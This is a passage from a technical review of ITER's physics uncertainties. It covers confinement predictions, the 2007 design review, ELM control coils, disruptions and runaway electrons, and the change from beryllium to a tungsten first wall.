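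Their case became public on 6 December 1996, when *Science* ran an article headlined "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor". According to Fusion Program Notes' *Media Event* (1996), a newsletter item from an American fusion association, the two physicists had been warning ITER's scientists since March 1995. They thought the machine might return no more than a few times the energy used to heat it. Marshall Rosenbluth, ITER's chief scientist, called the theory "a remarkable intellectual achievement", while Anne Davies, head of the US fusion programme, said she was still fairly confident of ignition.

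ITER's Technical Advisory Committee, then meeting in Tokyo, replied the next day. Its statement, printed in Fusion Program Notes' *Response to Science Article* (1996), described extrapolation from the databases as the most validated method available and said that turbulence models needed more testing before anyone relied on them for numbers. Fusion Power Associates' *FPA Letter to Science* (1996) quoted the minutes of an ITER expert group, which had found that the Texas model did no better than the others under test. The other models predicted adequate performance. David Baldwin, a theorist at General Atomics, objected that the Texas model failed at the edge of the plasma and did not describe the energy lost by electrons.

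Baldwin was right about the edge, and the modellers had already admitted it. Dorland and colleagues had taken the temperature near the edge from measurements, and the paper with the 3.4-second forecast said that nobody could predict the height of the pedestal. Baldwin's other point was less fair, since the paper did calculate electron heat loss, as a ratio to the loss from ions. The comparison with other models was also weaker support for ITER than its supporters suggested, because if several models fit existing machines equally well but disagree about ITER, the existing data cannot show which is right. The forecast of failure relied on an unproven theory of the edge, but predicting success also meant assuming that the edge of a much larger machine would follow the old pattern.

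An official American review took a middle position four months later. Dorland and Kotschenreuther sat on its physics sub-panel, and Baldwin was on the main panel. Conn, Baldwin and colleagues (1997), in *Review of the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) Detailed Design Report*, called the 6-second prediction optimistic. The design report gave an uncertainty of 30 per cent either way, but the panel thought 50 per cent more appropriate, which meant a confinement time of 3 to 9 seconds and a gain anywhere from about 4 to ignition. The critics' 3.4 seconds was within that range. The panel would not promise ignition, but it still endorsed the machine as an experiment because even a gain of 4 would allow physicists to study a plasma with strong alpha heating.

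Later comparisons with more complete simulations showed that the method behind the Texas model overestimated turbulence close to the critical gradient, so its predictions for the core were too pessimistic. The question about the pedestal remained. The cheaper redesign dropped ignition, the goal the critics had thought least likely to be met, but its target of a tenfold power gain still depended on ordinary H-mode confinement.

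### What newer data and simulations predict

The H-mode database has grown since 1998. In 2021, Verdoolaege and colleagues added results from JET and ASDEX Upgrade taken after both machines had changed to metal walls. Their preferred fit predicts a somewhat shorter confinement time for ITER than IPB98(y,2) does, possibly because confinement rises much less steeply with machine size in the new fit. Even a modest reduction would matter because ITER's gain depends strongly on confinement.

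Scaling laws also give different predictions for high-pressure plasmas. In *On the extrapolation to ITER of discharges in present tokamaks*, raising the plasma pressure relative to the magnetic field strongly reduces predicted performance under IPB98(y,2) but has little effect under the other formulas compared. The choice of formula therefore matters most for the high-pressure plasmas that ITER may try after its standard ones.

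Simulations of turbulence have improved far more than the scaling laws. In 2004, *Progress in Physics Basis and its Impact on ITER*, by Shimada, Campbell and colleagues, reported a predicted gain of about 10 from a theoretical model of the core joined to an empirical model of the pedestal. In 2024, *Prediction of Performance and Turbulence in ITER Burning Plasmas* used 70 detailed turbulence simulations at five positions in the plasma and predicted a gain of 9.4.

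Di Siena, Bourdelle and colleagues (2025), in *First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma*, went further and simulated turbulence across a continuous region, from near the centre to about 60 per cent of the way out. Their code alternates between simulating the turbulence for a fraction of a millisecond and adjusting the temperature and density, until the heat flowing out matches the heating. After 30 rounds on a supercomputer, they obtained a gain of 12.2 with 53 MW of heating, or about 650 MW of fusion power. A faster, simplified model of the same plasma had given a gain of 8.5, or about 450 MW.

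Three gains between 8.5 and 12.2 are good news for ITER, but they are not three independent confirmations. Di Siena and colleagues took the conditions at the outer boundary of their simulation from the simplified model, which set the pedestal pressure to match a separate theory of edge stability. They also found the core extremely stiff, as the Texas group had. At fixed points in the plasma, changing the gradients by 10 per cent changed the heat flow by up to 100 per cent. Conditions in a stiff core still depend on those at the edge, and if the pressure there were 10 per cent lower than assumed, fusion power might drop by about a fifth. The simulated turbulence included neither impurities nor alpha particles, although the calculation included the heat that alpha particles deposit.

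Under the current plan, described in *The new ITER baseline, research plan and open R&D issues* (Loarte, Pitts and colleagues, 2025), ITER is still meant to reach a gain of at least 10 at 500 MW of fusion power, now with a tungsten wall that makes plasma contamination a greater concern. The external heating available in the first deuterium-tritium phase will rise from 73 MW to between 103 and 120 MW. This should make H-mode easier to reach and could maintain the fusion power of a plasma that loses heat too quickly. It cannot restore the gain, however, because gain is fusion power divided by external heating power. Producing 500 MW of fusion power with 103 MW of heating would mean a gain of less than 5.

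### How far ITER lies outside the data

Existing tokamaks have run at ITER's magnetic field and density and with plasmas of similar shape, so for these quantities the formula interpolates between measurements.

Predicting ITER's confinement requires extrapolating in size, because JET, the largest tokamak in the original database, has a major radius of about 3 metres, less than half of ITER's. Extrapolating that far magnifies the effect of a small error in an exponent. If confinement rose with the radius to the power of 1.77 instead of 1.97, a prediction that was correct for JET would be about 16 per cent too high for ITER. More recent statistical work, such as *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), treats interpolation and extrapolation as separate tasks, since a method that interpolates well can still fail at extrapolation.

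ITER will also combine conditions that smaller machines have mostly produced one at a time. Conn and colleagues pointed out that most plasmas in the H-mode database were well below the density limit, well above the H-mode threshold and rotating quickly, which helps suppress turbulence. ITER's plasmas will be close to both that limit and that threshold, and will rotate slowly. The panel cited experimental and theoretical evidence that such conditions reduce confinement, but could not say by how much.

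No machine has yet had alpha heating on ITER's scale. In JET, nearly all the heat came from external systems, and operators controlled how much to apply and where. In ITER, most of it will come from alpha particles produced by fusion reactions, whose rate depends on the temperature and density that the heating produces. A fit to data from existing machines therefore can't include this feedback at full strength.

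ITER will test these uncertainties at different times. In the first phase of the research plan, Loarte and colleagues expect the machine to reach its full current of 15 MA in L-mode, and to achieve H-mode in deuterium at up to half the full current and field. Those plasmas will show whether the scaling law holds at ITER's size, several years before the machine runs on deuterium-tritium fuel and alpha particles provide most of the heating.

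## Plasma instabilities and the 2007 design review

Governments negotiated the ITER Agreement on the basis of the 2001 design and its price. Engineers and physicists kept finding problems with that design during the talks. *The Status of ITER; The ITER Design Review* (Janeschitz, 2007) reports that the designers recorded about 35 larger changes between 2001 and 2005, but no body existed to approve them. Some 200 known issues stayed open until 2006. A revised baseline that the team submitted in 2004 was never formally accepted.

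The 2001 design was also less finished than the title "final design report" suggested. The designers had only a year for detailed work after choosing among three options for a smaller machine. Mitchell (2026), in *Magnets Systems Including Vessel Coils*, writes that the report lacked detailed drawings, often left out tolerances, and in some cases did not establish how a factory would make the parts. No formal agreement bound the partners between 2001 and 2006, so any further research was voluntary.

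### The review and its limits

The review, coordinated by Janeschitz, began in November 2006, the month the members signed the Agreement. About 150 experts sat in eight working groups, and about 160 other people carried out studies for them. The members added about 250 issues to the existing 200, so the groups started with roughly 450 "issue cards" (430 in ITER's own news report). The groups merged the more urgent cards into about 80 families. In physics, they reduced about 80 cards to 14.

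The groups were short of time because the project wanted to order the vacuum vessel, magnets and buildings on schedule, and these take longest to make. Griffith (2007), in *The ITER design*, reports that the groups also had to keep to the 2001 design wherever possible and stay within the Agreement's cost, scope and schedule. They finished in December 2007 with 14 major changes, including new coils inside the vacuum vessel and a complete redesign of the tritium plant.

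The design review was not entirely finished that September, as 61 of the project's 139 change requests were still under study. In November, Janeschitz reported that the ITER Organization had rejected several physics proposals and that its Science and Technology Advisory Committee (STAC), a panel of outside experts, had just asked it to reconsider them.

The physics proposals mattered because ITER has little performance margin. It would have to run routinely at its full design values, which Janeschitz noted was "not standard" on existing machines.

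### Vertical stability

The coils that pull ITER's plasma into a tall shape also make it unstable. If the plasma moves up or down a little, the forces on it push it further in the same direction. This movement induces currents in the surrounding metal structures that slow the plasma. Those currents fade, so the control system has to change the field in the outer coils quickly enough to return the plasma to its place. If it fails, the plasma hits the wall, causing large heat loads and the strongest electromagnetic forces the machine has to bear.

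ITER's thick, double-walled vessel hinders this second step. Its electrical resistance is low, so currents in its steel walls screen the plasma from the correcting fields applied from outside. Mitchell gives the resistance around the ring as 40 millionths of an ohm in the 1991 concept and 8 millionths in the 2001 design. The designers had also hoped to put copper stabilising shells in the blanket, but ruled them out because of the forces in a disruption.

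Physicists measure the margin as the largest sudden displacement from which the system can recover, divided by the plasma's half-width, which is 2 metres in ITER. Tokamaks operating at the time needed a margin of at least 0.05 for reliable control and 0.1 for robust control. Hawryluk and colleagues estimated the original ITER system's margin at about 0.02. It could therefore have recovered from a displacement of about 4 centimetres, while the standards from existing tokamaks required 10 to 20.

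The remedy was a pair of coils inside the vessel, one above and one below the middle of the plasma, where the steel cannot screen their magnetic field. *Design of the ITER In-Vessel Coils*, by Neumeyer, Brooks and colleagues, describes a version that engineers sized for a test case in which control switches off, the plasma drifts up 16.5 centimetres, and the coils then bring it back.

The 1991 concept already had two such loops in roughly the same place, but the designers removed them during the 1990s, partly because they had also made the plasma less tall. Mitchell writes that analyses from 2001 onwards showed the control was not robust, and that people were already discussing internal coils then. So the physics of vertical stability was not really unknown when governments priced the machine, but the project had no way of acting on the warning.

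### The current profile

The poloidal field coils also have to cope with changes in how the plasma current spreads across the plasma. A number called the internal inductance describes this:

lᵢ = 2V⟨Bₚ²⟩ / ((μ₀I)²R)

V is the plasma volume, I the plasma current, R the major radius and μ₀ a physical constant. ⟨Bₚ²⟩ is the average of the squared poloidal field, the part of the magnetic field that runs the short way round the torus. The value is high when the current concentrates in the centre and low when much of it flows near the edge.

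The designers had specified the coils for values from 0.7 to 1.0. Teams at JET, ASDEX Upgrade and DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, then ran small-scale imitations of a full ITER pulse. In H-mode the plasma's edge grew hot and carried more of the current, and the value fell as low as 0.6. Data from another American tokamak, Alcator C-Mod, showed that the value could reach 1.2 before the current began to ramp down. The real range was about twice as wide as the specified one.

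At the low end of the range, some outer coils reach their field or current limits, and the control system can no longer hold the plasma's shape accurately. High values make the plasma harder to stabilise vertically and use up the central solenoid's capacity to drive the current, possibly before the main part of the pulse begins.

A European team estimated that stronger outer coils would cost about 8.4 million euros. One of them would have used niobium-tin, a superconductor that tolerates higher fields than the planned niobium-titanium. The ITER Organization preferred to cool the existing design further, to 3.8 degrees above absolute zero. Janeschitz objected that the project had been keeping this extra cooling in reserve in case a coil failed. The eventual compromise kept niobium-titanium in all six coils and used some of that reserve. Hawryluk and colleagues list the extra cooling along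 with a higher rating for the conductor, more turns in two coils, a new position for the lowest coil and a reshaped divertor.

### Field ripple

Eighteen toroidal field coils can't produce an even field. The field is slightly stronger beneath each coil than in the gaps between coils, and the difference is largest at the plasma's outer edge. Physicists define this ripple as (Bmax − Bmin) / (Bmax + Bmin), using the strongest and weakest field along that edge. They had long known that ripple lets fast particles, including alpha particles, escape. Two experiments in the years before the review suggested that ripple also makes the rest of the plasma lose heat faster.

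Physicists installed pieces of magnetic steel in Japan's JT-60U to even out the field. Average ripple at the outer edge dropped from about 1.7 to 1 per cent, and confinement time rose by about 15 per cent. At JET, physicists could vary the ripple more cleanly by running different currents in alternate coils. Raising it from 0.08 to 1 per cent reduced confinement by up to 20 per cent at low density, but only modestly at high density. The loss of confinement was visible at 0.3 per cent, the first step above the minimum.

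ITER's plan already included steel inserts in the vessel to reduce ripple, but these results implied that the remaining ripple might still reduce performance. The project approved a study on lowering it to a level "as low as reasonably achievable", without a numerical target. Nobody knew how ripple reduces performance, so the amount ITER could tolerate was also unknown. The test modules for breeding tritium will also disturb the field because they contain magnetic steel.

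Reducing the ripple may, however, worsen ELMs, the most serious problem on the review's list. JT-60U's ELMs grew larger when the ripple fell, and some of JET's largest ELMs, which expelled a quarter of the energy in the edge region, occurred at low ripple.

### ELMs

In H-mode, pressure builds up behind the insulating layer at the plasma's edge. The steep pressure gradient drives an electric current there, and the two together eventually exceed a stability limit. Filaments of plasma then burst out within a few hundred microseconds in what is called an edge-localized mode (ELM), the layer collapses, and the cycle starts again. Lang, Loarte and colleagues, in *ELM control strategies and tools*, report that ELMs do no damage in medium-sized tokamaks but that the largest ones in JET had already melted parts of its divertor.

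In slides from 2000, Campbell expected each ELM in ITER to release about 10 megajoules (MJ). By the time of the review, the estimate had risen to 20 MJ, a fifth of the energy in the edge region, and the divertor could tolerate only about 1 MJ. New tests of divertor materials had lowered the limit, and measurements had shown that ELMs concentrate their heat on a smaller area than physicists had assumed. Lang and colleagues later lowered the limit further, to 0.66 MJ, which would require a thirtyfold reduction in the energy of each ELM, though they call some of the assumptions behind that figure conservative.

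Uncontrolled ELMs were expected to damage the divertor severely. They would strike it a few times a second, or 500 to 1,000 times in one full-power pulse. If each removed only a tenth of a micrometre of tungsten, the divertor would last fewer than a hundred such pulses. Tungsten entering the plasma could also cool it enough to cause a disruption.

One answer is to trigger ELMs early, before much energy has built up, which operators can do by firing small pellets of frozen fuel into the plasma's edge. In existing machines, ELMs carry away 20 to 40 per cent of the power the plasma loses, whether they come as a few large bursts or many small ones. ITER's plasma would lose about 79 MW across its edge, so ELMs would account for 16 to 32 MW. To keep each ELM to 0.66 MJ, operators would have to trigger 24 to 48 per second.

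In the best controlled experiments, pellets had reduced the energy of an ELM by 40 per cent, but ITER needed a reduction of at least 95 per cent. Pellets also shorten the confinement time. On ASDEX Upgrade it varied as the ELM frequency to the power of −0.16, so a twentyfold increase in frequency would shorten it by 38 per cent, far more than ITER can tolerate. Those experiments used fairly large pellets, and smaller, faster ones may do less harm. To keep the method available, the review raised by about two thirds the amount of gas that ITER must be able to handle in a standard pulse.

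The other way to control edge-localized modes (ELMs) is to hold the pressure gradient at the plasma's edge just below the point where they begin. Coils near the plasma add a weak, uneven magnetic field, called a resonant magnetic perturbation, whose pattern follows the twist of the field lines at the edge. Heat and particles then leak out a little faster, which limits the gradient. On DIII-D, this eliminated large ELMs while confinement stayed as good as the scaling law predicts.

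In the evidence that Hawryluk and colleagues reviewed, magnetic perturbations had fully suppressed edge-localized modes (ELMs) only on DIII-D. On JET, ELMs became smaller and more frequent. On three other tokamaks, perturbations triggered ELMs in plasmas that had none. With DIII-D's usual coil settings, suppression worked only when field lines near the edge circled the machine the long way between 3.2 and 3.8 times for each turn the short way, but the experiments imitating ITER's standard pulse ran at 3.

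The physicists sized ITER's coils with a rule drawn from DIII-D. The coils' field creates chains of magnetic islands, which are closed loops of field inside the plasma, and in DIII-D the ELMs stopped when the zone of overlapping islands was wide enough. But two spherical tokamaks, MAST in England and NSTX in Princeton, were calculated to meet this condition and still had ELMs, so the rule was incomplete at best. A likely reason was the position of the coils, since MAST and NSTX had used a single row at mid-height, while DIII-D's coils sat above and below mid-height, inside the vessel.

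One working group proposed 36 coils for ITER. The ITER Organization estimated the cost of three arrangements, and Janeschitz thought only the 36-coil arrangement was likely to work. He suggested placing the coils between the two shells of the vacuum vessel, which would have delayed the vessel by about six months. The resulting design has 27 coils on the vessel's inner wall, behind the blanket. Each of the nine sectors has an upper, a middle and a lower coil. Having three rows gives the operators more freedom to match the perturbation to the field lines.

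### From carbon to tungsten

The 2001 design used carbon where the divertor takes the most heat, tungsten elsewhere in the divertor, and beryllium on the first wall. Carbon suits a machine whose operators are still learning, because it does not melt. A large ELM or a disruption erodes it but leaves no melted edges to overheat in the next pulse.

Eroded carbon combines with the hydrogen fuel, including tritium, and settles as a film in hidden parts of the vessel. The tritium in the film is lost as fuel and adds to the radioactive material inside the machine. No known method could remove such films routinely in ITER. The review therefore excluded carbon from the tritium phase. ITER would start with carbon while operators learned to control its plasmas, then switch to an all-tungsten divertor.

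This plan delayed the experience with tungsten that operators would need most. The designers first extended the tungsten surfaces upwards so that plasmas at half the full current could rest on them. In October 2013 STAC recommended using tungsten from the first day. Griffith (2013), in *ITER advisory board gives green light for technical changes*, cites successful prototype tests in St Petersburg and an experiment on JET in which physicists deliberately melted a little tungsten without seriously affecting the plasma. The ITER Council approved the change that November, which avoided replacing a whole divertor but also gave up the forgiving material on which operators were supposed to learn ELM control.

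### Fitting the coils into a finished design

At the same meeting, the Council added the in-vessel coils to the baseline, six years after the review had called for them. The formal change request dates from 2008, and Mitchell dates its approval to 2011. By then engineers had designed most of the parts around the coils.

Ordinary insulation cannot be used inside the vessel because the coils must survive intense neutron and gamma radiation at 100 degrees Celsius or more. The engineers instead chose a copper tube insulated with magnesium oxide and enclosed in a steel jacket. Industry made such conductors, but not at the 59-millimetre diameter that ITER needed. The coils required more than 4 kilometres of this conductor, according to *Design of ITER's in-vessel coils converging* (Daly, 2010).

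STAC praised the "considerable progress" on prototypes in 2013, before any were complete. A prototype ELM coil then failed during manufacture, and in 2015 the project moved the work from its vacuum vessel team to its magnet team, which redesigned both the conductor and the coils. The project could not move the coil supports to fit the new design, because it had fixed their positions on the vessel wall in 2013 and safety rules prohibited any repair of them until 2023. Over half of the ELM coil supports were significantly out of place, and Mitchell expects workers to reposition about a tenth of them. The building also lacked enough shielding for the cooling water, which becomes radioactive as it passes through the coils.

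Mitchell calls the stability coils an obvious "add-on" with significant extra risks of failure, and writes that those who decided to adopt the in-vessel coils seriously underestimated their complexity. He was a magnet engineer, so his account favours the team that took over, but the dates support his main point. Coils that might have been routine in a 2001 design became one of the more awkward parts of the machine because they were added after the vessel.

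### What the changes cost

In November 2007 Janeschitz estimated that all the changes from the review would cost 150 million euros, give or take 50 million, and called the figure very preliminary. The ELM coils accounted for 40 to 55 million and cold tests of the magnets for 30 to 50 million. Most of the other changes cost little or nothing.

The total was about 2.5 per cent of the construction cost in the 2001 plan, which was 5.9 billion euros in 2008 money. Even if the reviewers' estimate was several times too low, the direct cost of these changes would explain only a small part of ITER's later overruns. The estimate may have been too low because the reviewers had been told to stay within the agreed cost, and they priced the ELM coils before there was a workable design and before the added costs of a failed prototype and misplaced supports. There seems to be no public figure for what the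 coils have cost since. The estimate also left out the cost of changing other components to fit the coils, which is harder to trace and may well be larger.

### How well ELM suppression is understood

Perturbation coils have now suppressed ELMs on several tokamaks, so ITER no longer relies on a single machine's result, but the explanation for the suppression is less secure. *The Role of Edge Resonant Magnetic Perturbations in Edge-Localized-Mode Suppression* (Hu, Nazikian and colleagues, 2026) states that the causes of suppression "are still not well understood", although the work seems to date from around 2020. In its simulations of DIII-D plasmas, suppression begins when the perturbation breaks through the plasma's screening at the inner side of the steep edge layer. A narrow magnetic island forms there and limits the pressure. A second island further out lets particles escape, which explains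 why the coils also lower the density.

The simulation reproduces the finding that suppression in these DIII-D plasmas works only below an edge density of about 3 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre. ITER's average density will be three times higher. Suppression in DIII-D also needed a fast-rotating plasma, and ITER's will rotate slowly. Hu and colleagues nevertheless predict that the perturbation will penetrate more easily in ITER. In their model, screening depends on how fast the plasma flows across the field lines, and they expect that flow to be slow in ITER. The prediction is encouraging, but it comes from a code that models the plasma as a straight cylinder, and no existing machine can test it under ITER's conditions.

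The coils may also make H-mode harder to reach. ITER will probably have to switch them on before the plasma enters H-mode, because even the first ELM could be large. *Assessment of 0-D L-H Power Threshold Scaling and Regression Stability in DIII-D* (2026) notes that perturbations can weaken the sheared flow at the edge that is thought to suppress turbulence, and so raise the heating power needed for the transition. ITER's margin over that threshold was already small. The lower density is another drawback. Pellets could replace the lost fuel, but in some experiments they triggered the ELMs that the coils were suppressing.

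ITER's first H-mode plasmas, at up to half the full current, will be a fairly safe way to test this. An uncontrolled ELM in these plasmas should release at most about 5 MJ, a quarter of what one would release at full power.

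## Disruptions and the change of wall material

ELMs would wear down ITER's divertor over many pulses, but a single disruption could cause a water leak that requires a long and expensive repair. The plan that the ITER Organization submitted to its Council in June 2024 replaces the beryllium on the first wall with tungsten. This is the largest change that physics has brought about since assembly began, and the danger from disruptions was a main reason for it. Pitts, Loarte and colleagues, in *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline*, also cite technical delays and the need for a more workable nuclear safety case, which have little to do with plasma physics.

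### What happens in a disruption

A disruption starts when an instability breaks up the magnetic structure that holds in the heat. Within milliseconds the plasma loses almost all its stored heat, about 350 MJ in ITER at full power. This loss, called the thermal quench, can melt the surface of the divertor and of any wall panel the plasma touches.

In the current quench that follows, the 15 MA current dies away in a fraction of a second because cold plasma conducts electricity poorly, and the energy of its magnetic field turns into heat. Pitts and colleagues describe one worst case in which this energy is 670 MJ. As the current falls, the plasma also drifts up or down into the wall, which puts a large electromagnetic force on the surrounding metal.

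The falling current also creates a strong electric field around the ring. Collisions hold most electrons back, but the faster an electron moves, the less it collides. A few electrons that are already fast therefore accelerate almost to the speed of light. These runaway electrons knock others up to speed, and their number grows like an avalanche. Loarte and colleagues describe the growth in their paper on the research plan as

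log₁₀(runaway current / starting current) = α × I,

where I is the plasma current in megaamperes and α lies between 0.7 and 1.4. Every extra megaampere thus multiplies the possible growth by 5 to 25, so tests on tokamaks with small currents say little about ITER. The avalanche stops when the runaways carry all the remaining current, which could be as much as 10 MA.

Runaway electrons hit a small area and deposit their energy below the surface. On JET, a beam that delivered about 100 kJ or less appreciably damaged beryllium tiles. ITER's runaways could carry 20 MJ, and more if the magnetic field transfers energy to them while they strike the wall. If enough heat reaches the copper alloy behind the armour, water can leak from the cooling channels into the vacuum vessel.

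### Why beryllium, and what went wrong with it

Beryllium atoms have only four electrons and lose all of them in a hot plasma. They then radiate little, so the plasma can tolerate a fair amount of beryllium. The metal also binds oxygen, which keeps the vacuum clean. JET used a beryllium wall and a tungsten divertor to imitate ITER, and its plasmas started more easily with beryllium than they had with carbon.

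Beryllium's drawbacks became clearer as the project worked out how to build and run the machine. Beryllium is toxic, and the measures to protect workers would have slowed assembly. It also erodes quickly, and the eroded material, like carbon, traps tritium as it settles. Operators might have had to replace many panels after the first three deuterium-tritium campaigns.

Beryllium's low melting point, 1,287 degrees Celsius, was the biggest problem. Each wall panel consists of narrow fingers with gaps of about a millimetre between them, which stop large electric currents from circulating. Molten beryllium could bridge these gaps. In a later disruption, even a mild one, currents through the joined fingers could produce enough force to break the panel. ITER would therefore have needed very effective protection against disruptions at any plasma current above about 7 MA, less than half the design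 value.

Tungsten melts at 3,422 °C. Pitts and colleagues compared beryllium and tungsten using the same computer code. In a current quench, beryllium melted substantially at 7.5 MA, while tungsten started to melt at 11 to 12 MA. In the worst case at 15 MA, tungsten lost at most 0.4 millimetres, about a seventh as much as beryllium did.

Tungsten had less of an advantage in simulations with a second code from the same paper, which includes the vapour that forms over a melting surface and shields it. Beryllium evaporates early and in large amounts, so it shields itself well, and the two metals melted to similar depths. Tungsten already melted at 10 MA in these simulations. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025), in *Change of wall material from beryllium to tungsten in the new ITER*, report more favourable results from newer three-dimensional simulations, with only local melting even at 15 MA.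 Tungsten's benefit is clearer for the thermal quench, which should no longer melt the first wall in ordinary disruptions.

Tungsten also stops runaway electrons in a shorter distance. The designers have made the armour 12 millimetres thick where runaways are most likely to strike and 6 millimetres elsewhere. Loarte and colleagues calculate that a thick panel could just survive a runaway current of up to 9 MA without leaking if the beam ended within about a millisecond and many panels shared the load. If the beam took 100 milliseconds to end, more magnetic energy would feed into it, and the limit would drop to between 2 and 4 MA. The largest impacts would also remove several millimetres of armour, so a panel could not survive many of them. ITER cannot run on deuterium-tritium fuel with either metal unless it has a working defence against runaways.

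### The price of tungsten

A tungsten atom has 74 electrons and keeps some of them even in the centre of ITER's plasma, so it radiates strongly there. The plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium, or a few tungsten atoms for every 100,000 electrons. Above that level, the core radiates so much power that too little crosses the edge to maintain H-mode. The new wall adds about 600 square metres of tungsten to the 140 in the divertor. Unlike beryllium, tungsten does not capture oxygen, and oxygen ions that hit the wall knock tungsten into the plasma.

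The best evidence comes from ASDEX Upgrade in Germany, which has run with all its plasma-facing surfaces in tungsten since 2007. In two plasmas with the same heating, the one with bare tungsten walls radiated 4.5 MW and the one with boron-coated walls radiated 3.4 MW. In another pair, confinement was 1.1 times the standard scaling law's prediction with bare walls and 1.3 times with boron. Tungsten from the wall also reaches the core far more easily than tungsten from the divertor. When the operators moved the plasma closer to the wall, the tungsten in the core roughly doubled, although the wall was still releasing only about a tenth as much as the divertor.

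ASDEX Upgrade also showed that a tokamak can operate with bare tungsten. After maintenance in 2008, without any boron, it reached the planned current in five pulses and H-mode in four more. Heating the centre of the plasma kept the tungsten concentration at a few parts in 100,000, the level ITER needs.

Researchers ran experiments on the Chinese tokamak EAST specifically to inform ITER's decision. With fresh boron on its tungsten limiter (a block on which the plasma rests), EAST reached good H-mode confinement with 1.5 MW of microwave heating, half of what it needed without boron. In separate start-up tests on the limiter, the plasma radiated about 60 per cent of its power and stayed stable. Simulations suggest that this is because extra tungsten cools the plasma's edge, and a cooler edge knocks out less tungsten. But when the operators switched the microwaves from the centre to the outer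 part of the plasma, it disrupted almost at once. Pitts and colleagues have not yet established how far tungsten caused this. EAST is also an imperfect model for ITER because most of its wall is molybdenum.

These experiments suggest that an H-mode plasma with tungsten walls is secure if the core radiates no more than half the heating power and the power crossing the edge is at least 1.5 times the H-mode threshold. ITER would narrowly miss the second condition. Pitts and colleagues assume that about 100 MW will cross the edge in a plasma with a gain of ten, which is 1.4 times the 70 MW threshold that Hawryluk and colleagues estimated. Early JET plasmas with the beryllium wall and tungsten divertor ran at ratios between 1.0 and 1.5, so ITER's small shortfall does not rule out success.

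Tungsten should also behave differently in ITER than in present machines (Schneider 2025). In those machines, particle beams fuel the core and spin the plasma, and both effects help tungsten collect in the centre. ITER's beams will do little of either, so turbulence should spread the tungsten out. At the edge, ITER should have a steep temperature gradient and a gentle density gradient, which together push tungsten outwards. Most tokamaks have the opposite conditions, but JET reproduced ITER's conditions in some very hot plasmas, and less tungsten got in. This is encouraging, but it makes ITER dependent on an effect that few experiments have shown.

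### How large is the risk to the gain of ten?

Pitts and colleagues combined a model of wall erosion with a simulation of the whole plasma. Most of the erosion came from neon, which operators will add to cool the divertor, and from tungsten ions returning to the wall. Even with the strongest tungsten source in their set of cases, the simulated ITER plasma kept a gain of ten with 50 MW of heating. With a source about three times as strong, the core radiated 70 MW, the plasma needed 90 MW of heating to stay in H-mode, and the gain fell to about 6. They call the risk to the goal "rather low".

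Many of their assumptions were pessimistic. For example, they assumed that none of the tungsten leaving the divertor surface falls straight back, though in experiments most of it does. But they also assumed that ELMs were already under control, and they admit that nobody can predict the thin plasma next to ITER's wall, which determines the erosion. Loarte and colleagues expect that the core may radiate about half the power in the first attempts at high gain. With the strongest tungsten sources in their newer simulations, producing 500 MW of fusion power takes 70 to 90 MW of heating, which implies a gain of about 6 to 7.

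So the risk looks low for the eventual goal and moderate for the first attempts. The ITER Organization, which proposed the change, did much of this analysis, and the work continues. *From startup to burn* (2026), a conference contribution, says that the gain must be reassessed for the new wall. Van Blarcum, Pshenov and colleagues (2026) expect the magnetic fields of the ELM coils to affect both the release of tungsten and how long boron coatings last.

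### Boron and more microwaves

Boron will replace beryllium as the material that captures oxygen. Operators will deposit a layer about 50 nanometres thick by running a weak electrical discharge in the vessel for about 11 hours, using helium and diborane, a gas of boron and hydrogen. They can do this only with the main magnets off, so at most once every two weeks. At full performance, the layer should last for about 50,000 seconds of plasma, or roughly two weeks of operation. Where the plasma touches the wall directly, the coating will disappear after a few pulses, so it won't keep tungsten out of the plasma.

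Like beryllium, boron eroded from the coating traps tritium as it settles. If operators applied the coating often, boron would account for most of the trapped fuel, though they control how much boron goes in. In the first research phase, the limited number of electrodes may make the coating ten times thicker in some places than in others. Tests on ASDEX Upgrade and the French tokamak WEST suggest that this unevenness matters little if there is enough boron overall.

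The heating systems changed more. The table gives the power delivered to the plasma in megawatts, and the totals are the sums for the separate systems.

| | 2016 plan, DT operation | First research phase | First DT phase | Second DT phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwaves | 20 | 40 | 60–67 | up to 67 |
| Radio waves | 20 | 10 | 10–20 | up to 20 |
| Particle beams | 33 | none | 33 | up to 49.5 |
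| Total | 73 | 50 | 103–120 | up to 136.5 |

Most of the added heating will come from microwaves because they can heat the centre of the plasma, where tungsten does the most harm. Radio-wave antennas can create electric fields that knock tungsten off nearby surfaces, so the project will test one antenna before deciding whether to double its power. According to Barabaschi, the microwave system will need 48 gyrotrons (the tubes that generate the microwaves) in the first phase and 72 in the next.

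The extra heating also helps because about 100 MW is enough to develop high-current H-mode plasmas in deuterium alone. This uses far less of ITER's neutron allowance than the earlier plan to switch to tritium at half current. But the microwaves have a fixed frequency, so they heat the centre of the plasma only at certain magnetic fields. ITER will therefore develop its plasmas at just 2.65 and 5.3 tesla, instead of raising field and current together.

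### Learning to stop disruptions

The first research phase will use a temporary wall without water cooling. Its panels absorb the heat themselves, which limits strong heating to about 30 to 50 seconds but means a damaged panel cannot leak. The most exposed panels will be solid tungsten, and the others will be cheaper tungsten alloy or coated steel. The divertor below will already be water-cooled, so operators plan to use the in-vessel stability coils to push a disrupting plasma upwards, away from it. They must do this at least 10 milliseconds before the current quench starts.

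ITER's main defence against disruptions is a set of 27 injectors that fire pellets of frozen hydrogen, neon or a mixture of the two, each 28.5 millimetres across. The pellets shatter just before they enter the plasma. Neon spreads the heat over the whole wall by radiating it, while hydrogen makes the plasma denser and slows electrons before they can run away. More neon gives better protection from heat but makes runaway electrons more likely. A tungsten wall needs less neon because it tolerates more heat.

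Tests have not settled whether the injectors will work well enough in ITER. Barabaschi lists several problems:

- In some experiments, the fragments did not penetrate the plasma properly.
- Runaway beams ended harmlessly only below a certain gas pressure.
- The gas that drives the pellets can arrive first and set off the thermal quench too early. Engineers are developing a muzzle brake to hold it back.
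- Earlier assumptions about how the pellets break up proved inaccurate.

Adding a little neon to the hydrogen pellets may ease the first two, but physicists are still calculating how far this result applies to ITER.

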